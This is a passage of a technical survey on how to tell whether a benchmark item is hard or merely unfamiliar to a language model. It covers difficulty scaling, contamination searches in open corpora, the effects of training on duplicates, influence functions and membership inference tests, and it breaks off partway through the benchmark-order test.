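*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses item response theory to study whether training a model on easy problems helps it solve hard ones, and vice versa. Earlier studies had disagreed, perhaps partly because many relied on human judgments of difficulty and used only two or three levels.

For each of six benchmarks, Kordi and colleagues collected the answers of 4,354 to 5,870 language models from a public leaderboard. They fitted the one-parameter formula to each benchmark separately and divided its questions into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. To check the scale, they tested newer models that they had not used in the fit, and these models' accuracy fell steadily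 from the easiest bin to the hardest.

Fine-tuning on one bin helped most in neighbouring bins. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on the next few bins but poorly from about the middle of the scale upwards. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions reduced accuracy on easy ones. On ARC, a school science test unrelated to Chollet's puzzles of the same name, training on any bin had almost no effect on the others. Kordi and colleagues conclude that a high score on a hard benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on easy questions.

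Some of the weak transfer could be due to the small amount of training data. A tenth of MMLU-Pro is about 1,200 questions, and a tenth of ARC is only 117. The bins may also differ in more than difficulty. BBH contains many different tasks, so its hardest bin could consist largely of tasks that are rare in its easiest. And because the scale doesn't separate difficulty from familiarity, questions in neighbouring bins may be similarly familiar. The experiment is strong evidence that training at one point on this scale doesn't reliably help at distant points, but it doesn't show that difficulty itself limits transfer.

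The same study also compared the models' scale with human measures, and most of the correlations were weak. The strongest was 0.56, between difficulty and answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems. On MMLU-Pro the correlation with answer length was −0.28, so questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH, so a step count that works well for one kind of problem may be useless for another.

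### Changing the answer but not the task

An experimenter can try to hold difficulty constant instead of measuring it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression* with tasks that follow a fixed rule, such as decoding a message in which every letter is shifted the same number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whether the decoded message is an ordinary sentence or a string of unrelated words, so a solver that only followed the rule would do equally well on both.

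GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. Some of its mistakes were fluent sentences that had little to do with the input. For example, it decoded a message that should have read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

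That message used a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is more than 100 times as common in internet text. So McCoy and colleagues found two effects of familiarity, one from how common the task is and one from how probable the answer is. An evaluator who controls only for how common the task is could mistake the effect of an improbable answer for difficulty.

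These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released that year and trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

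At first, o1-preview scored about the same on common and rare versions of the tasks. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests were too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. In one, the model sorted words into alphabetical order (the common version) or reverse alphabetical order (the rare version). When all the words began with the letter i, so that the first letter no longer helped, the model did substantially better on the common version. Rare versions also sometimes took more tokens even when accuracy was nearly the same. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

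Reasoning models have advanced a great deal since o1-preview, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current systems. The design is still useful, and so is the lesson that equal scores near 100% don't prove that two tasks are equally familiar, because making both tasks harder or counting the tokens used may still reveal a difference.

### Easy questions that current models get wrong

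Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam rising from them.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score counts a family only if the model answers all four of its questions correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. On that score the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once.

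A fall from 97% to 86% is smaller than random slips would produce. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in particular families. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on whole families. That is an average of 0.35 errors per 16 answers. Because all the errors are in 7.6% of families, those families average between four and five errors each. If the slips were independent, families with any errors would average only 1.2. Most of Astra's errors thus seem to come from something about the questions.

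Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, errors about position, direction or path made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so the exam's design partly explains why most errors were visual, but 73% is still higher than the share of questions with images. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

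The benchmark is partly circular as a measure of how models do on easy questions. It includes an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. If each model got any easy question wrong 3% of the time by chance, then over 20 attempts in all, 46% of easy questions would pass this filter. The questions that pass therefore reflect both real weak points and chance errors, so scores on them don't show how models do on easy questions in general. This matters less for a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not among the five, though related models may have the same weaknesses.

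The evidence that the questions are easy for people does not have this defect. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered every original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. But with only four raters, a question that only half of all people can answer would pass such a check 31% of the time.

### Telling the causes apart

A model can fail an easy question because it misperceives an image, because of how its input is split into tokens, because of an occasional slip, or because the question is unfamiliar. An evaluator can test for each cause by changing one thing at a time.

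| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Replace the image with an accurate description in words | The errors disappear |
| Tokenization | Write the same content so that it splits into different tokens | Accuracy changes |
| Occasional slips | Repeat the same question many times | Errors are rare and scattered |
| Unfamiliarity | Compare common and rare versions with the same steps and format | Accuracy is lower on the rare version |

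Repeating a question is the easiest check, so it makes sense to do it first. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark of visual questions, including whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. Three models from different companies each answered no on all three attempts, when the expected answer was yes. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of a slip, the probability of one model failing all three would be less than 1 in 30,000. Consistent failure can also come from a faulty answer key, so the evaluator should check the key when several models give the same answer and it is marked wrong. On another question, about where a traveller entered a painted landscape, all three models answered "the lower-left side" and the expected answer was the bottom edge.

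A text description used to test whether a model misperceived an image must not solve part of the problem. If the question is how many mugs have no steam, a description that numbers the mugs has already done some of the counting. A better description would mention each mug separately, in no particular order. If a model that failed on the image answers correctly from this description, it could reason about the scene but had not seen it properly. If it still fails, something other than perception is at least partly responsible.

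Tokenization matters most when the task depends on individual letters, because a model usually receives a common word as one token or a few. Putting hyphens between the letters separates them into different tokens. But words spelled this way are also rarer than ordinary ones, so the evaluator should also use the hyphenated spelling in a question that doesn't depend on letters, such as what the word means, to measure how much the hyphens alone lower accuracy.

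The cipher experiments need a similar control. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode a message whose correct answer was the made-up word "rakibo". It described the method correctly but answered with the real word "ranker". It may have done so because "ranker" is more probable, but the difficulty may also have come from tokenization, since a made-up word is likely to split into more tokens. Comparing an ordinary sentence with the same words in scrambled order would test the effect of an improbable answer while keeping the tokens almost unchanged.

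Unfamiliarity is the hardest cause to establish, because evaluators can easily blame it for whatever the other checks leave unexplained. Bhatia's puzzle is an unusually clear case because the other causes hardly apply. There were no images, every tile was a single token, and the wrong move had a probability of 97%, which is too high for an occasional slip. For a large model, the evaluator needs pairs of questions that differ only in how common they are, such as 27 + 45 in base ten and base nine. The evaluator can also give the model a little practice on the rare version. If a few examples remove the errors, the model probably had most of the skill already.

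An error can have more than one cause. A model may miscount steaming mugs because it sees them poorly, and see them poorly because its training included few pictures with similar questions. Replacing the picture with a description in words would show that the failure lies in perception, but not why the model sees the mugs poorly. To find out, a developer could train the model on similar pictures and test it on new ones.

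## Searching a training corpus that is open

Searching a model's training data is a more direct way to check whether a problem is unfamiliar to it than using pairs of common and rare questions, which can only suggest this. Some developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of Olmo 3, a family of language models, and several earlier open models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 gigabytes. An evaluator can search such a corpus for a problem's exact wording, count how often its parts occur, and look for texts with a similar meaning. A person or machine then has to decide which of the similar texts are true duplicates.

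### Matching the wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Most contamination filters list the n-grams in a benchmark and look for training documents that contain any of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter that starts from any eight-token match and extends it token by token. The filter then scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare n-grams and requiring a closer match for short items. Without such weighting, a filter could remove a document just because it shares a stock exam phrase with the benchmark.

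Searching a corpus for a string of any length requires an index. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made 46 terabytes of text searchable. Their index relies on a list of every position in the text, sorted by the characters that follow each position. The positions where a given string begins are therefore next to each other in the list, so a program can count them without reading the corpus. An earlier index, *Infini-gram* (2024), covers 5 trillion tokens but needs 7 bytes for each. Xu and colleagues compressed theirs to less than half the size of the text. Building their index took one computer 50 days, and counting a string takes at most about 25 seconds.

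To test a benchmark item, they cut it into strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated

η = (strings that occur in the corpus) / (all strings in the item).

They called an item clean if η was below 20% and dirty if it was at least 80%. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web collection of 17 terabytes, 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled were dirty. For 83% of the dirty items across all benchmarks, the question appeared with its correct answer in the benchmark's own format. For 11%, the question appeared without its answer, which is much less useful to a model.

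Newer benchmarks looked much cleaner. None of the GPQA questions were dirty in DCLM-baseline, and at most 2% were in web crawls from early 2025. The rate for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, was never above 1.4%.

Finding no match means little, however, because the search only finds exact text. It is case-sensitive, and a paraphrase that changes one word in every six would leave hardly any 50-character string intact. *K2-Horizon* says that its own filter will not find paraphrased or translated items. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents training data machine-translated into 36 languages, says that translated test items can still inflate scores. The search also produces a few false positives. For example, the benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?" also appeared in a snippet of unrelated dialogue.

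### Counting how often the parts occur

Even if a test item never occurs in the corpus, its parts do, and counting them gives a scale of familiarity. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for arithmetic. They tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, on sums and products of a number below 100 and a number up to 50. They counted how often each first number occurs in the Pile and calculated the performance gap

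Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right overall, and Δ was 78 points. For addition it got 88% right, and Δ was 17 points.

Part of the gap probably reflects difficulty, since the most frequent numbers are likely to include 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by. Comparing similar numbers gives more convincing evidence that frequency matters. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher for multiples of 24 than for multiples of 23, and 23 is rarer in the Pile. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times, which is enough for the model to have learned them. The training data may have had too few examples of multiplying them, which a count of single numbers does not measure.

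The result is now mainly of historical interest. It was early evidence that a model's accuracy on a simple task can depend on its training corpus, but this dependence disappears when the task becomes easy for the model. GPT-J itself showed almost none when converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

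cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A program can embed the corpus and the benchmark and rank the training texts by their similarity to each test item.

Spiesberger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3. They embedded all the data from the later training stages but only 1% of the pretraining data, because their budget did not cover the rest. Even so, they compared each test item with about 350 million texts. The 1% sample easily misses rare duplicates. If a test item had 100 duplicates in the pretraining data, the sample would contain at least one of them only 63% of the time.

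Cosine similarity alone doesn't identify duplicates. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8 the share was only 60% to 85%. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the closest matches by the functional definition, which asks whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item. They then rechecked the accepted pairs with a second prompt.

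They found duplicates for all of MBPP's items and for 76% of the 468 problems in their other programming benchmark, which come from contests on the website CodeForces. Xu and colleagues, using exact matching, found duplicates for only 1.4% of MBPP's items. The two studies searched different corpora, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

Standard filters would probably have missed most of these pairs. Only 15% of the CodeForces pairs, and 2% of a sample of MBPP pairs, repeated the test item almost word for word. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked up what developers reported about decontamination for nine model releases, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named compares wording. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a check of meaning, and it doesn't explain how the check works.

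How worrying the 76% is depends on what counts as a duplicate. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the sampled MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm. Reworded versions of the same problem in the same language made up 10% of the CodeForces pairs and 19% of the sampled MBPP pairs.

In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training example finds the stretch with the largest sum in a list of numbers. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second. A programmer who knows the algorithm still has to notice this, so the two problems are duplicates only for a learner who would notice the conversion.

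The judge also compared tasks without checking whether the solutions worked. For an exercise on the volume of a sphere, it accepted a program that multiplies by "(4/3)" in a language where integer division makes this 1, so the program's answers are a quarter too small.

To check the judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled a set of pairs themselves and ran the judge on each pair ten times. On CodeForces, it missed 30% of pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, so they conclude that their totals are probably too low. But false alarms could make the totals too high, because most candidate pairs are not duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce one false duplicate per problem on average, and they confirmed only about 2.5 pairs per CodeForces problem. The judge raised no false alarms on the 46 CodeForces pairs they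 had labelled as related or unrelated, but 46 pairs are too few to rule out a rate of 1%.

This objection does not apply to the MBPP result, because the closest match was already a duplicate for 90% of items. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate only 28% of the time, and the 76% figure depends on finding at least one duplicate among many weaker candidates.

### What training on duplicates does to a score

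Finding a duplicate doesn't prove that it raised the score. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's 1,000 logic puzzles, but the model's score on the benchmark rose only from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct attempts without showing the model a worked solution to copy.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. One benchmark was the murder mysteries from MuSR, 250 long stories in which the reader must decide which of two suspects is guilty. A program generated each story from a tree of facts. The researchers made semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing facts that did not affect the solution. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for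 training.

The table gives accuracies in percent. "Seen" is the half whose duplicates were in the fine-tuning data. Ranges cover the different kinds of semantic duplicate the researchers tried. The control benchmark is a related test they used to check whether the gain carried over.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact duplicates, seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen / unseen | Control, before → after semantic duplicates |
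|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | True Detective: 28.3 → 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1 → 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, scores on both halves rose from 66% to about 87%. The model can't have recalled solutions to the unseen half, so it must have learned something about how to solve such stories. Fine-tuning on merely similar texts from the corpus left the score between 65% and 69%.

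Olmo 3's score also depended on which model wrote the worked solutions. Opus 4.5 itself scores 91.6% on these mysteries. When the researchers used solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, Olmo 3 reached only about 82%. Some of the gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning. A fairer comparison would have used different puzzles solved by the same model.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern shallow generalization, meaning that gains extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. For MuSR, the gains on unseen items are well supported, but the evidence that they don't extend to related benchmarks is much weaker, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on True Detective, the control for MuSR. A model that can barely do a test may improve at the underlying skill without its score changing.

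The other two benchmarks don't provide the missing evidence. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered the score by more than 8 points, so there was little gain that could have carried over. In addition, the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, the control, have little in common with logic puzzles.

On MBPP, the gain did carry over to another benchmark. Scores on HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks, rose by 11.7 points, compared with 7.2 on MBPP's unseen half. If the runs are treated as independent, these rises are about 2.2 and 1.5 standard errors, so the transfer to HumanEval is better established than the gain on the unseen half. The gain transferred possibly because the semantic duplicates included several differently built solutions to each exercise. Exact duplicates, which lacked this variety, did not help on HumanEval.

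The researchers acknowledge that their controls are imperfect and recommend choosing controls on which the model already scores well above chance. So far, most of the evidence for the full pattern of shallow generalization comes from one benchmark with an insensitive control.

In real training, duplicates are mixed with much other text. To imitate this, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. They then fine-tuned three models on either 10,000 ordinary examples or the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR stories (four for each of 125 stories). After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 stories was as follows:

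| Model | Without duplicates | With duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

Three models gained by similar amounts, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the Olmo result is less solid than the others. After five passes, the two versions of Olmo did equally well on the unseen stories, and part of the later difference arose because the version without duplicates got worse.

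The "realistic" duplication rate is also uncertain. The Olmo 3 data contain no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the rate comes from a benchmark of common beginners' exercises, and most hard benchmarks probably have fewer duplicates. But Spiesberger and colleagues think closed corpora may contain more duplicates than Olmo's, because developers now rephrase text on a large scale.

The experiments are strong evidence that a modest number of related examples can raise a score by about ten points even when no test item has leaked. An evaluator who finds many semantic duplicates should therefore not treat the remaining items as novel, even though they have no duplicates. The experiments don't settle whether the model learned a narrow trick or a broader skill.

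### Density instead of a yes or no

A judge sorts training texts into duplicates and non-duplicates, but familiarity comes in degrees. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, proposed measuring how densely the training data surround a test item. Their method, kernel density estimation, adds up a contribution from every training text and divides by the number of texts, n:

density(q) = (1/n) · Σ K(xᵢ, q).

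Here q is the embedding of the test item, xᵢ is the embedding of training text i, and K is a function that shrinks with distance. One common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, q) = e^(−|x − q|² / 2h²).

The bandwidth, h, sets how quickly a text's contribution shrinks with distance. If all embeddings have length one and h is 0.5, an exact copy contributes 1, a close paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.67, and an unrelated text with a similarity of 0 contributes 0.02. If h is 0.1, the same paraphrase contributes only 0.00005.

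In a first experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 100,000 examples, mixing in exact copies or paraphrases of 1,000 MMLU questions. Density rose around the leaked questions, and higher density predicted higher accuracy. This confirms that the measure can detect a leak, though the researchers had made this one large enough to detect.

The results were weaker for natural variation in pretraining data. The researchers split a version of the Pile into 3.5 billion short segments and tested Pythia, a model trained on it. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For segments from the Pile itself, perplexity fell as density among the 1,000 nearest neighbours rose. For MMLU questions, density did not predict perplexity on the question and only slightly predicted perplexity on the correct answer.

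At this scale, the full sum is useless because the distant texts outweigh the near ones. With h at 0.5, 3.5 billion unrelated segments would contribute about 64 million to the sum, while 1,000 exact copies of the test item would add only 1,000. The researchers therefore had to look at the nearest neighbours separately. The way the corpus is cut into segments also matters, and they did not test other ways of cutting it.

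A more basic weakness of density is that it counts any nearby text, whether or not that text teaches the solution. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, nearby texts that were not duplicates helped little. Density is better suited to ranking many items by familiarity than to deciding whether a model's training data contained the key step of one hard problem.

### Tracing answers to training documents

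All these methods compare texts with texts and leave the model out. Influence functions bring it in by estimating how its answer would change if a training document had counted for slightly more. One could find out exactly by retraining the model without the document, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. The estimate is

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the training loss on document x. The two gradients (∇) describe how f and L change as the weights change. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, corrects for some weights being easier to shift than others. A large positive value means training on the document made the answer more likely.

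In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

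For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Documents that influenced reasoning were more likely to demonstrate a procedure. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to slope questions with different numbers, whereas the influential documents were different for most factual questions.

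Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine procedures from many documents when they reason and don't simply retrieve answers. But they looked at only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data, so their sample may have missed highly influential documents that contained the answers. They checked for this and found steps of the solution in the sample for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that had not ranked highly for influence. They found a complete answer for only one of the 20, so the check is stronger for steps than for whole solutions. They also left out the fine-tuning data, which may have contained similar exercises.

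The result is reasonable evidence that these models could do a simple calculation without having seen its answer, but it doesn't show that the calculations were novel to them. A slope question is still familiar if dozens of documents explain how to calculate slopes, and a search for its answer would miss those documents. An evaluator should search for the method as well as the problem and its solution. For a sum in base nine, they would look for lessons on carrying in other bases. The method may also be explained in another language, since some of the influential documents that answered the factual questions were in Spanish or Portuguese.

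Newer attribution work goes into finer detail. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* uses influence functions to attribute reasoning to individual training examples, sequences and even tokens. But a high attribution score may reflect a shared format more than a shared skill. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four options, or structured data, and compared the gradients that the examples produced, as many attribution methods do. Gradient similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same answer format, but about zero between versions of the same benchmark in two very different formats.

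Kim and colleagues' finding doesn't refute Ruis and colleagues, who studied pretraining documents, used a method that includes the correction H, and ran control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. The correlations between reasoning questions were mostly absent in the controls, though Ruis and colleagues noticed that some of the correlation seemed to come from how the steps were formatted. Kim and colleagues' finding is a good reason to repeat any attribution with the same question in a different format and see whether the same documents rank highest.

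The most convincing check is still to remove the supposedly influential documents and retrain. Ruis and colleagues did this with fine-tuning data, and accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of documents at random. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to check attributions by retraining. For a single hard problem, it usually takes less compute to start with a model that lacks the skill and fine-tune it on the few documents most likely to have taught the method. Even if that model still fails, a larger one might have learned the method from them.

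## Inferring what a model has seen when its corpus is closed

An evaluator can't search a secret corpus or retrain a closed model with a suspect document removed, but can query the model for signs that it has seen a problem before. Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers call texts that were in the data "members" and all others "non-members".

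The main methods differ in what they compare and in how much access they need:

| Method | What the evaluator compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model's loss on the item with a threshold | Token probabilities |
| Min-K% | The same, for the item's least probable tokens only | Token probabilities |
| Reference model | The loss under the tested model and under another model | Token probabilities from both |
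| Order test | The benchmark in its published order and in shuffled orders | Token probabilities |
| Completion | The model's continuation of an item and the real one | Text output |
| Rewritten benchmark | Scores on the original and on a rewritten version | Text output |
| In-context examples | The loss on an item with and without other items in front of it | Token probabilities |

If a service returns only text, the evaluator is left with completion and the rewritten benchmark.

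### Tests based on the probability of a text

Training on a text x lowers the model's loss L(x), the average of −log p over the text's tokens, so an unusually low loss may indicate that x was in the training corpus. The simplest test flags every text whose loss is below a threshold. It also flags texts that are merely easy to predict, such as a list of the even numbers up to 200, which has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it.

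Several methods try to correct for this. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, because predictable texts compress well. Another subtracts the loss of a reference model, L(x; model) − L(x; reference), so that a text that is easy for both models scores near zero. Min-K% averages −log p over only the k% least probable tokens. With k = 20, a 200-token text is scored on its 40 least probable tokens. An unseen text probably contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, whereas training on the text should have raised those probabilities.

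In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried these four methods and a fifth on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUC on the Pile as a whole was 0.513 for loss, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference model. No method exceeded 0.6 except on computer code. Two likely reasons for the low scores are that a model usually makes about one training pass over its huge corpus, so a single text changes the weights very little, and that members and non-members share many phrases.

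The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, is much more thorough. The researcher trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and fits a normal curve to the losses in each group. The score for the tested model's loss is then

Λ(x) = p(loss | trained with x) / p(loss | trained without x).

According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), strong membership inference attacks typically require training dozens of reference models under matching conditions, which is too expensive for large models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks on smaller models to find out whether simpler tests fail only because they use little compute. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models per attack,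 the best AUC was 0.699 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data.

Outsiders could not do this to a closed commercial model, so 0.699 is a generous estimate of what they could achieve on models of that size. Larger models may be easier to test, since both studies found that the tests tend to work better on bigger models trained on the same data. Repeated exposure to the data also makes it easier to detect. For a model with 140 million parameters, Hayes and colleagues found that the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. A benchmark that hundreds of websites have copied should therefore be easier to detect than a problem that appeared once on a forum.

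### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model has seen 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and a test catches 3% of seen items at a false-alarm rate of 1%. (These numbers are invented.) It flags 3 of the 100 seen items and 9 of the 900 unseen ones, so the probability that a flagged item was seen is

0.1 × 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 25%.

Three out of four flags are wrong, and the absence of a flag is even less informative. The model has seen 97 of the 988 unflagged items, so the absence of a flag lowers an item's probability of having been seen only from 10% to 9.8%.

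Real results look similar once adjusted for how rare members are. In one of Hayes and colleagues' experiments, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores were members. But half of all the texts were members, so a high score multiplied the odds of membership by only 713/287, or about 2.5. If one text in ten were a member, a text with such a score would have a 22% chance of being one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise found that the share of flags that are correct drops substantially when members are rare and the model generalizes well. The scores were still somewhat useful for ranking items.

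Weak signals can add up over a whole benchmark. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many items an evaluator must test for an 80% chance of detecting exposure at a 5% false-alarm rate:

m ≈ (2.486 / (α·e))².

Here α is the share of items the model has seen, and e is the average difference in score between seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. If α is 10% and e is 1, the evaluator needs about 620 items. If e is 0.2, the evaluator needs about 15,500, more than the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU's test set. For small samples, the formula also underestimates how many items are needed. It prescribed too few in all nine cases that passed a check for differences between the seen and unseen texts, and the actual chance of detection in those cases was between 1% and 74%.

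A negative result may therefore just mean that the test had too little data. Shihab and colleagues also showed that detection depends on the form of exposure. They continued training a small Pythia model on four copies each of up to 200 question-and-answer items, then compared its loss on these items with its loss on held-out ones. After subtracting the same gap in a matched model that hadn't trained on the items, the average difference was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled, in units based on the matched model's scores. When the training text contained only the answers, the difference was −0.01, so the method failed to detect that the model had seen them.

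### Unseen texts that were merely newer

Some early studies reported much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8. To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need texts they know the model has not seen, and an easy way to get them is to use ones published after the model's knowledge cutoff. But newer texts differ from older ones in many ways unrelated to membership.

Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect with Wikipedia. When members and non-members came from the same period, the reference-model test had an AUC of 0.579 on the largest Pythia model, and Min-K% had an AUC of 0.517. When they replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards and kept the model and tests the same, the AUCs rose to 0.796 and 0.719, respectively.

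Anyone can tell without a language model that an article about a 2023 event didn't come from a 2020 copy of Wikipedia. In *SoK*, a review of this research, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that used only the word counts of each text and never queried the model. It found strong differences between members (texts in the training data) and non-members in all six evaluation datasets they examined. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion with similar classifiers and recommends discarding such datasets.

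A sound evaluation of membership inference needs members and non-members from the same source and period. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one in *CheckMIABench* by comparing texts that a model processed before a saved checkpoint with texts from the same distribution that it processed afterwards. This requires public training data and checkpoints, so it can test the methods but can't audit a closed model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can know a test's false positive rate without properly sampled unseen texts. For a closed model, such texts are usually unavailable, so the objection is hard to avoid unless the evaluator can control the random sampling.

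### The published order of a benchmark

The order test creates it by shuffling. As Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Oren and colleagues (2023) compared a model's loss on a benchmark in its published order with its loss in random orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. The evaluator shuffles the items N times and calculates

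p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + N).

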